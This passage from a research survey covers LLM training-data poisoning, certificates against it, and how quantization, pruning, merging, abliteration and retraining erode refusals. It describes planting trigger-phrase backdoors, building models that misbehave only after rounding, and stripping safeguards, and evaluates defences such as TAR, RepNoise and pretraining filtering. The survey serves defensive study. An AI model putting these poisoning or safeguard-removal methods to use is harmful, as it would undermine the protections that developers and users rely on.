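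Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight models and 0.0035% for the smallest models.

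They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples in which the model complied with a harmful request that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, as did the model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned with a secret phrase.

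These attacks produced gibberish, a switch from English to German, or compliance with harmful requests, and nobody measured the models' goals. The models are also far smaller than the largest in use, and a cleverer attack might need fewer than 100 documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Even so, a poisoning budget should be a count of documents rather than a percentage. In the largest dataset here, even a 0.1% limit allows about 155,000 poisoned documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used, some 600 times the number that was enough.

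On that basis, a useful certificate for a pretrained model would have to cover at least 250 documents. With voting, this requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models would give each about half a billion, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the experiment. With differential privacy, keeping a probability of 0.001 below 0.01 against 250 planted documents would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.009, over a hundred times smaller than in the example above.

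The voting certificate assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model. In these experiments, 100 poisoned documents were not enough, so a committee would probably resist far more poisoning than anyone can prove.

### A certificate for fine-tuned language models

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker published what they describe as the first certificate for text generation under poisoned fine-tuning data, in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Their method starts with a committee of fine-tuned models that vote on each token. The ordinary voting rule isn't enough because each token depends on the ones before it. If an adversary can change the third token, a guarantee about the fourth that assumes the third is unchanged no longer holds.

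They also distinguish stable answers from valid ones. An answer is stable if no adversary within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no adversary within the budget can make the committee produce anything on a list of harmful outputs. Stability is often stricter than necessary. Whether cleaning advice begins with "You" or "To" makes no difference, as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

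Validity is usually easier to guarantee, because a harmful token with few votes has to overtake every rival. Suppose 100 models cast 50 votes for token A, 30 for B, 15 for C and 5 for a harmful token H. The usual rule shows that A survives any 9 changes. For H to win, the adversary must first move 20 votes from A to H, which leaves A and B tied at 30 and H at 25. The adversary must then move 4 more votes to H, taking some from both A and B, so H can't win with fewer than 24 changes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes this minimum for any target token, and they extend it to phrases and multi-turn conversations.

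The paper reports valid tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software) when an adversary may modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another setting, it certifies validity in over 90% of cases against 9 changes, over stretches of 20 or more tokens. For models trained on human preferences, it could guarantee stability for 8 tokens, about half a sentence. Supervised fine-tuning on written answers was much more secure than a common method of training on preferences. The committees also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

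A budget of 9 is far below the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, although the two figures concern different stages of training and different attacks. The certificate also covers only outputs that someone has listed as harmful. The whole committee must vote on every token, and Ghitu and Wicker call the resulting delay an open challenge. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the committee faster but weakens the guarantee.

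### People who choose both the data and the algorithm

These certificates are useful when a developer or well-intentioned customer has data that may contain a few planted examples. They help little against a hostile customer of a fine-tuning service, who supplies the whole dataset. The company could set the budget to cover every example, but Abstract Gradient Training then gives only the trivial bound that each weight moves by at most the learning rate times the clipping level at every step. This bound is again a box of weights, and nobody can certify a useful one for a language model.

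These guarantees don't constrain someone who holds the weights, because they all assume a dataset near $D$ and the developer's own training procedure. He can raise the learning rate, drop the clipping and train on ten harmful examples of his own. If the developer published a voting committee, he can fine-tune one member and delete the others. If the developer trained with differential privacy, the guarantee technically still holds whatever he does next, but it limits only the influence of examples that other people planted in the developer's data, and he can fine-tune the model on his own examples without needing those.

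## Quantization, pruning, merging and direct editing

Certificates for training data do not apply to changes made without further training. People often quantize, prune, merge or directly edit a finished checkpoint, usually to make it smaller or to give it a skill that another model already has.

### Four operations on a few weights

For example, a unit with weights 0.80, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 multiplies each of its four inputs by the matching weight and adds up the results. When every input is 1, it outputs 1.03.

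Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values, which take less memory to store. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a simple rule for rounding a block of weights to $N$ bits:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.80 divided by 8, or 0.1. The weights become 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0, and the output becomes 1.0.

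Pruning deletes weights, often the smallest, and some methods delete whole layers. Without the last two weights, the unit outputs 1.11, close to 1.03. But for a request that sets only the last two inputs to 1, the output goes from −0.08 to exactly 0, so the unit no longer has any effect in that case.

Merging combines models of the same design, usually ones fine-tuned from the same parent. If a second model has the weights 0.60, 0.51, −0.12 and 0.24, the average of the two has 0.70, 0.41, −0.12 and 0.14. In a variant called task arithmetic, the user starts from the parent and adds or subtracts the changes that several fine-tuning runs made to it.

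A direct edit computes new values for a few weights so that one fact or behaviour changes. Suppose a layer stores facts in a table $W$, which turns the pattern $k$ for a question into the pattern for an answer. To make the answer $v$, the editor can use

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Suppose $W$ maps every pattern to itself, so the question $(1, 0)$ gets the answer $(1, 0)$. Setting $v = (0, 1)$ changes that answer to $(0, 1)$ and leaves the answer to the question $(0, 1)$ unchanged. But the answer to the related question $(1, 1)$ changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$, so an edit aimed at one fact can alter others that overlap with it.

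### Why changed copies escape examination

People compress models mainly to save memory. A model with 7.6 billion weights takes about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and under 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) lists military handhelds with 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory among the devices that need compressed models. People merge models to combine skills without collecting training data, and edit them to correct one fact without retraining.

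Quantization, pruning, merging and direct editing usually happen after the developer has finished testing. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, note that many users download the full model and round its weights on their own machines, using functions built into popular software. Dardini and colleagues call this a validation–deployment gap, because the user runs different weights from the ones the developer tested.

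Users who check a compressed model often look first at the quality of its text and test its safety later, if at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether text quality can substitute for a safety test.

### What ordinary rounding does to refusals

Kadadekar compared 45 quantized versions of six models, from four families, with the least compressed version of each model. The study measured quality by comparing answers with reference texts, and safety with harmful requests and other tests. It called a version a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality stayed within 2 points of the least compressed version's, and a near-hidden danger if quality stayed only within 5 points.

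| Rounding format | Versions tested | Hidden or near-hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 to 4 bits | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 2 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

GGUF is a family of formats for running models on ordinary computers, while AWQ and GPTQ are more elaborate methods of choosing the rounding. In the worst case, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of a Llama model with about a billion weights by 68 points and raised its quality score by 8, so a user who checked only quality would have thought the model had improved.

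The number of bits explains little, since none of the six 4-bit GGUF versions had the fault and seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions did. Inspecting the models' internals didn't help much either, because the activation direction associated with refusal barely moved in any AWQ or GPTQ version, including those whose refusals had collapsed. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 others, but Kadadekar calibrated it on the same models. The study also has only one author, covers no model larger than 7 billion weights, and used AI models to judge the answers.

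*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects using human judges. Five linguists rated the answers that versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave to 1,067 difficult questions. They judged 90.6% of the original model's answers safe, 90.8% after a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 78.8% after a 2-bit method called QUIP#. But a method's effect on safety can depend on the model. On a Mistral model, QUIK was the least safe of the three 4-bit methods, and an AI judge rated 76.4% of answers safe, down from 84.8% before quantization.

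More recent models show the same unevenness. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark. After plain 4-bit rounding, the model complied with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, and with other unsafe requests 19.0% of the time, up from 14.7%. With 300 prompts, chance could explain the smaller rise but probably not the larger one. Under AWQ, compliance with the other unsafe requests fell to 11.0%. A smaller Qwen model seemed to become much more compliant at 4 bits, but 42% of its answers were repetitive nonsense, up from 3%.

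*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now outdated. When words were sampled with unusually high randomness, 4-bit AWQ quantization raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 29.8% to 42.4%. The paper's table of original models lists 0.3% for Llama, but under different sampling settings, so comparing it with 42.4% would greatly overstate the effect of AWQ.

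*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and also finds mixed results for rounding a finished model, including a report that moderate rounding can improve resistance to jailbreaks. It finds more consistent damage from methods that continue training while they round. I take these results to mean that an examiner can't judge an untested model's safety from its format. Nearly all of these figures concern refusals. The deception test comes closest to measuring a model's dispositions, but it measures whether the model will deceive when a user asks it to, so any conclusion about goals is an inference.

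### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Rounding can also undo an earlier change to the weights. In unlearning, a developer trains a model to forget specific material while keeping its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, Harvard and Amazon used six unlearning methods to make models forget news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the resulting models and tested what they retained.

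Models unlearned with methods that protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. One model kept 13% of its knowledge of the novels at full precision and about 89% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits restored far less.

Their explanation is that unlearning moves the weights very little, so the original and unlearned models mostly round to the same values. Suppose unlearning moves every weight by 0.001. In a 4-bit format covering a range of 0.2, the permitted values are 0.0125 apart, so only about 8% of the weights round to a different value. At 8 bits the permitted values are less than 0.0008 apart, so practically every weight rounds to a different value.

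This can't be the whole explanation. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, the 8% that change move by 0.0125, which is 12.5 times as far as unlearning moved them, so the average shift is the same as before rounding. The evidence that the knowledge returns is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest unlearning with a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. This reduced how much of that knowledge returned after quantization, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge should therefore test the quantized versions as well. A failed refusal is visible when a user asks a harmful question, but an examiner can check for failed unlearning only if she knows what the model was supposed to forget.

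### Deleting weights and layers

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) made researchers take pruning seriously as a safety problem. Springer and colleagues cite it for finding that deleting about 3% of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, makes safety collapse, while deleting a similar share elsewhere leaves the model's abilities intact. They treat this as evidence that safety depends on a few sensitive directions. However, ordinary users who prune a model don't choose weights for their importance to safety.

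Ordinary pruning is also harmful, at least when it removes whole layers from small models. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that such pruning lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts in every model family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%.

People usually retrain a pruned model briefly to recover its abilities, and the choice of retraining data strongly affects which prompts it refuses. In the same study, the original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored both tendencies. A method that retrained only on other data produced a model that refused just 6% of harmless prompts, but also just 50% of unsafe ones.

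Pruning can also be designed to make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that deletes weights associated with unsafe answers, and reports that refusals on one set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model gave a much lower probability to the opening words of an unsafe answer. Judging the safety of a pruned descendant therefore requires knowing which weights were removed and what data the retraining used.

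### Combining models

Unlike the other operations, merging gives a result that depends on another model, which the examiner may never have seen. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when a certain weight is above 0.5, and that this weight is 0.9 in an aligned model and 0 in a badly aligned partner. An equal average has a weight of 0.45 and complies, while a mixture with 60% of the aligned model has 0.54 and refuses. Real refusals don't depend on one weight, but the example shows why the proportions matter as well as the partner. In 2024 Hammoud and colleagues found that merging in one poorly aligned model could spread its misalignment to the merged model. Any such result holds only for particular partners and proportions.

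Testing each partner's outputs cannot certify the merged model, even if every partner passes. For example, the two-weight models $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both multiply their input by 1, but their average, $(5.5, 0.55)$, multiplies its input by about 3. If an output of about 3 were forbidden for an input of 1, both partners would pass and the merged model would fail. Models fine-tuned from the same parent rarely implement the same function with such different weights, so practical merges usually avoid this problem.

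### Rewriting a behaviour

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.1-8B that had been edited to remove its ability to refuse, a change known as "abliteration". The method relies on the finding that refusals depend heavily on one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. The linguists rated 58.7% of the edited model's answers safe and 37.0% unsafe, compared with 90.6% and 7.4% for the original.

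Both models averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The edited model scored lower on ethics and physical health, and much higher on illegal activities. It could still identify safe answers, but it no longer refused. An examiner who used only the average would have seen no difference between the models.

### Models that misbehave only after compression

Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an adversary can also publish a language model designed to behave well at full precision and badly once a user rounds its weights. One of their models, a coding assistant with 3 billion weights, wrote code free of the tested vulnerabilities 82.6% of the time before rounding, but only 2.8% to 7.2% of the time after rounding to three common formats. The unmodified model scored 70.5% at full precision, so a user comparing the two before rounding would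 have preferred the dangerous one.

This is possible because many different sets of weights round to the same values. With a step of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Dardini and colleagues prove that two full-precision models can behave differently and still round to exactly the same compressed model. A verdict on a full-precision model therefore does not necessarily hold for the compressed one, even when the rounding is entirely predictable.

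They also built translation models for a military setting. At full precision, the models translated "friend" and "enemy" correctly, but after rounding, up to 85% of the translations swapped the two. The researchers generated their test messages artificially, which may have made the fault easier to plant. When the models were rounded to a format the researchers had not prepared for, how well the fault survived depended on the format and the model, so finding no fault in one format doesn't show that a model is free of it in another.

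*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extends the result to pruning. Its experiments covered five models and three pruning methods, and produced models that looked benign until a user pruned them.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared defences on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights, which they had prepared with three kinds of attack. Before rounding, the models complied with 0–15% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the attack, and afterwards with 78–92%. They tested these defences, among others:

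- **Random noise.** Noise of 0.001 per weight cut compliance to below 6% in every case. At a tenth of that strength, one attack still succeeded against three of the models between 33% and 48% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell how much noise is enough.
- **Reversing the shift.** A method called QVec counteracts the change that rounding makes to the weights. It worked about as well as the stronger noise but lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 5 to 11 points. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) similarly proposes removing the hidden behaviour by task arithmetic.
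- **Restoring the layers' outputs.** Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, gives each layer of the full and the rounded model the same harmless inputs, finds the main ways in which their outputs differ, and adds a small correction. A compact version takes about 3% more memory. On Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the full version brought compliance below 4%. Across all four models it raised MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points compared with rounding alone. It also worked against a newer kind of attack that largely defeated the other defences.

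ReQOR pulls the rounded model back towards the full-precision one, so it preserves any fault that was missed when the full-precision model was verified.

An adversary may not need to publish weights. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a short text that, added to any harmful request, would make the 4-bit Qwen model comply while the original still refused. The text widened the gap in compliance between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The effect is modest, but it means developers should test prompts on the quantized model too.

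### Which results an examiner can test

All four operations change weights without gradient steps, but they differ greatly in how many models they can produce.

| Operation | What the user chooses | Possible results from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | A format, and sometimes a few sample texts | One for each format that uses no sample texts |
| Pruning | A method, the share to delete, sometimes sample texts | Thousands in practice, far more in principle |
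| Merging | The partners and their proportions | More whenever someone publishes a compatible model |
| Direct editing | Any weights and any new values | Every model of the same design |

Quantization is the easiest to cover, but a weight ball is the wrong tool for it. Suppose a model's 7.6 billion weights spread over a range of 0.2, and a format rounds them to 16 levels. The levels are 0.0125 apart, so the errors lie between −0.00625 and 0.00625. Their typical size is

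$$\frac{0.0125}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.0036$$

and the total distance the model moves is

$$0.0036 \times \sqrt{7.6 \times 10^9} \approx 315$$

That is more than 80,000 times the distance of 0.0038 at which the certificate for Qwen2.5-7B falls to one half. For the rounded model to stay within that distance, the format would need about 1.3 million levels, or 21 bits per weight, which is more than the 16 bits of a typical unrounded file. (Real formats set a separate scale for each small block of weights, so their errors differ, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion.)

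Testing each quantized model directly is much easier. Bakman and colleagues proved that output tests can't show how a model will respond to training, but a quantized model is just another fixed set of weights, so output tests work on it as well as on any checkpoint. A small amount of training can still change its behavior sharply, so the test results no longer apply if the user fine-tunes it. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, covered 45 quantized versions in one study, so the amount of testing is manageable.

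Quantization formats that need no sample texts are predictable, so the developer can test exactly the weights that users will get. Other formats adjust the rounding to a small set of texts, and different texts give different models. Chen and colleagues applied one such 4-bit method, which also does some fine-tuning, to a Llama model using only ten examples. Harmful requests to the quantized model succeeded 18.5% of the time when the examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful. Egashira and colleagues note that one party usually runs the more elaborate methods once and then distributes the result. A developer can therefore publish those files, test them, and limit the verdict to files with the listed fingerprints.

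This solution weakens as the number of settings grows. An examiner could test three pruning methods at nine levels each, 27 models in all, and hope that the levels in between behave similarly. That may be adequate for users who run standard software. But it gives no assurance about someone who chooses individually which weights to prune, because the number of ways to choose 3% of 7 billion weights has about 400 million digits.

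For merging, the list of possible partners is never complete, because somebody may publish another model the next day. If 1,000 compatible models are public and the examiner tries nine proportions with each, she has 9,000 merged models to test. If users may add two partners, there are nearly 500,000 pairs, even before varying the proportions. The practical answer is for the person who merges the models to test the result or pay for the testing.

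Direct editing has no natural list of possible edits to check. Someone who knows enough about a model can set any weight to any value, so no capable model is safe under every possible edit. An examiner can only estimate the least skill and computation a harmful edit takes, which is probably not much. Hossain and colleagues name abliteration, alongside LoRA, as a way to strip a model's safeguards with little computation.

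## Making released models hard to retrain

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from retraining them into a harmful model, but can try to make that harder. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences since 2022. Most protect refusals or keep dangerous knowledge out of reach. None of the tests described here measured a model's goals, so any claim that such defences would protect good goals is an inference.

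Ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it seems to change so little. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reviews evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a small local change, a "wrapper", around abilities that stay in the model. Removing the wrapper brings back the old behaviour. A lasting safeguard has to affect the underlying abilities or the training that would uncover them.

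### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, makes the attack part of the defence. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse or to forget. They then repeat a cycle, 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals:

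1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps towards the unwanted behaviour, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of that behaviour the copy has regained.
3. Change the original weights in a direction that should leave the next copy with less of it.
4. In the same update, hold the original model's answers and internal activity on harmless text close to what they were.

In symbols, they look for the weights that minimise

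$$\lambda_{TR}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\, L_{retain}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average harm left after a simulated attack, the second is the damage to ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative importance. The third step is an approximation, since tracing how each original weight influenced the result of a whole training run may be infeasible. Tamirisa and colleagues instead calculate the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

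The measure used in the second step matters a great deal. Earlier work maximised the attacker's loss, but a high loss is a weak obstacle to retraining. Suppose one number $w$ sets the probability of a forbidden answer to $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = -10$ the attacker's loss is about 10, but its slope is almost 1 in size, which is close to the maximum. With a learning rate of 1, eleven steps raise the probability above one half. With a learning rate of 10, a single step raises it to about one half. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the loss, the model learned to raise it for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it stayed low at later steps. They did better by making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

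The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each model, usually of 500 steps, with different data and settings.

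On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. In the other two subjects, it scored 27.1% and 28.6% after attacks, close to what guessing would give. But TAR lowered the model's scores on general knowledge outside the protected subject by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

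Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR held up less well against adapters and against some learning rates unlike those in the rehearsals. They added some of the 26 attacks after these had broken earlier versions of the defence. This is good practice, but it means the final version was partly fitted to the test.

### Scrambling what the model knows

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which trains a language model until its representations of harmful text point in random directions. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes from a text. After this training, the representations carry little information about the harmful text that an attacker could use in fine-tuning. RepNoise trains every layer this way because information left in one layer could be enough to recover the harmful capability.

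Some unlearning methods also work on representations. RMU, one of the best known, aims to remove knowledge of a subject. Circuit breaking trains adapters that make a harmful example's representation perpendicular to the original, while keeping the representations of harmless examples unchanged.

Models relearned the information quickly in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, which suggests that these methods had not erased it. A model treated with RMU scored 31.2% on the biosecurity questions before the attacks and 64.9% after them, close to the 70.5% scored without RMU. For refusals, 74.5% of harmful requests succeeded against a RepNoise model after the attacks, slightly more than against ordinary Llama, although the RepNoise model came from an older Llama generation. The survey of fine-tuning security suggests that defences a developer applies before release help less as the share of harmful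 examples in the attacker's data rises. Someone who has the weights can train on harmful examples alone.

### Models that break when someone retrains them for harm

A developer could also accept that people will retrain the model and arrange for harmful retraining to ruin it. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed this under the name "task blocking", which makes a model harder to adapt to one harmful task while preserving its intended uses. The paper aimed only to raise the computation, data and skill that a harmful adaptation takes, as a supplement to licences and access controls. Training the model to do badly at the harmful task did not significantly raise these requirements. The paper instead used meta-learning, which trains a model to account for how it will respond to later training. TAR builds on this work.

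*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) goes further with a method called SEAM, which ties harmful learning to general damage. Take the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $g_h$, and the gradient of the loss on ordinary text, $g_o$. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to its training loss, and so pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. A small step of length $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

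$$-\eta\, \|g_o\| \cos(g_h, g_o)$$

The ordinary loss doesn't change if the gradients are at right angles (cosine 0), and it rises if they point in opposite directions (cosine −1). In the second case, if both gradients have length 1, a step of length 0.1 that lowers the harmful-task loss by 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by 0.1.

The idea is attractive because an attacker who succeeds gets a useless model. But the added term controls the two gradients only at the released weights. Both gradients change as soon as training begins, and they may stop opposing each other after a few steps. A developer would also have to check that a customer's harmless fine-tuning doesn't damage the model.

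### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

All these defences start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from ever learning it. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents related to biological threats, then searched the pretraining data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need any further check. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, determined which of the rest to drop. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

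O'Brien and colleagues also built a stronger filter, which skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They chose to err on the side of filtering too much, and this removed a good deal of harmless science.

O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models showed no visible loss in general ability. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions.

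O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected after pretraining. The filtered models also still lacked the filtered knowledge after a long run of harmless fine-tuning, which quickly defeated circuit breaking. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost something like a hundred dollars to rent, so even this unusually long test covers only attackers with small budgets.

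Filtered models can still use dangerous material in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, because the model then failed to answer questions even when given a passage containing the answer. But no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. They note that such a model probably gives limited help, since a person who can find the passage can also read it. A company that hosts its model could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied material, because it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

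O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the altered documents into the later stages of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

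The practical drawback of filtering is that it has to come before pretraining. A developer can apply TAR or RepNoise to an existing model, but filtering the data requires training a new one.

### Measuring resistance

Testers of tamper resistance should report how much retraining it took for the unwanted ability to return, which attacks they tried, and how much ordinary ability the model lost, all of which are easy to report misleadingly.

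Retraining effort is usually measured in steps, but the amount of text per step varies. The 500-step runs in the benchmark by Dahlgren and Muhamed cover at most about 8 million tokens. The 10,000-step runs by O'Brien and colleagues cover 305 million tokens, about 37 times as much text in 20 times as many steps.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers test them. TamperBench tries to close that gap by putting attacks, defences and tests into one open-source toolkit. It also searches over training settings, so that a defence doesn't look strong merely because the tester chose bad settings.

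Its 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, among them TAR and circuit breaking. All five failed against at least one attack, as did every other model in the benchmark. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that each defence's developers had published, so the failures were not caused by the testers applying the defences badly.

TamperBench measures lost ability with 560 questions from a hard general-knowledge test, which seems a fair stand-in for tests of other abilities. When that score fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by a tenth or more in 79–89% of cases. The harmfulness score is a weaker stand-in for other safety tests, as its correlation with three of them was only 0.54 to 0.71. TamperBench can also evaluate models that lack dangerous knowledge, but the published results concern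 refusals, so they don't test filtering.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tried to combine safety, ability and time into one number, the tamper resistance integral. At each step $t$ of a harmful fine-tuning run, they multiply a safety score by an ability score, and then add up the products over the whole run of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the run.

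Two models might each have a steady capability of 0.6 and a safety score that falls from 0.75 to 0.35 during a 500-step run, one at step 400 and the other at step 50. A test at the end would give them the same scores, but the integral is about 0.40 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Because safety and capability are multiplied at each step, a model that is safe but useless for the first half of the run, and useful but unsafe for the second half, gets zero. Multiplying their averages over the run would have given it 0.25.

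Dahlgren and Muhamed computed the integral for eleven models. The best was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, at 0.358. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The difference between the two Llama models is too small to mean much, because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

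The TAR model came last, at 0.145 (the paper's discussion of the same result gives 0.161). Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety score means that it got about 8% of the biology questions right, far below the 25% that guessing would give, probably because it often failed to give any valid answer.

Whether that counts against TAR depends on when the model broke. If harmful fine-tuning ruined it, then the defence worked as a self-destructing model should, and the integral lowered its score for working as intended. Rosati and colleagues, by contrast, count a model's collapse during an attack as a success for the defence. If the model was already in poor shape when it was released, ordinary users get a worse model in exchange for the safety. The integral can't distinguish these cases, because it averages over the whole run. For the same reason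 it doesn't measure recovery cost, since an attacker stops when the model is most useful to him, however well it did before or after.

### What other people's tests found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-tested earlier claims of durability. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both that paper and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks, made the model's text much less fluent and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison for these reasons, and because it is resource-intensive and delicate to apply.

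*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) showed that simple changes made without any training also defeat TAR and SEAM, raising the share of harmful requests that succeed from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. The paper proposes an extra training objective that developers can add to existing defences, but it lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%. TAR and SEAM probably fail because they make harmful knowledge hard to reach by fine-tuning but leave it in the model.

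The most useful comparison of defences comes from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, who retrained a dozen models on dangerous biology at five learning rates. They did this to evaluate a defence of their own, but they also tested RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to invent. The table gives the average number of steps before a model's score on the WMDP biology questions passed 60%. Runs stopped at 510 steps, and the table gives the final score for any model that had not reached 60% by then.

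| Model | Score before retraining | Lowest rate | 5 times that rate | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at the end | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% at the end | 40 | 30 | 33 |
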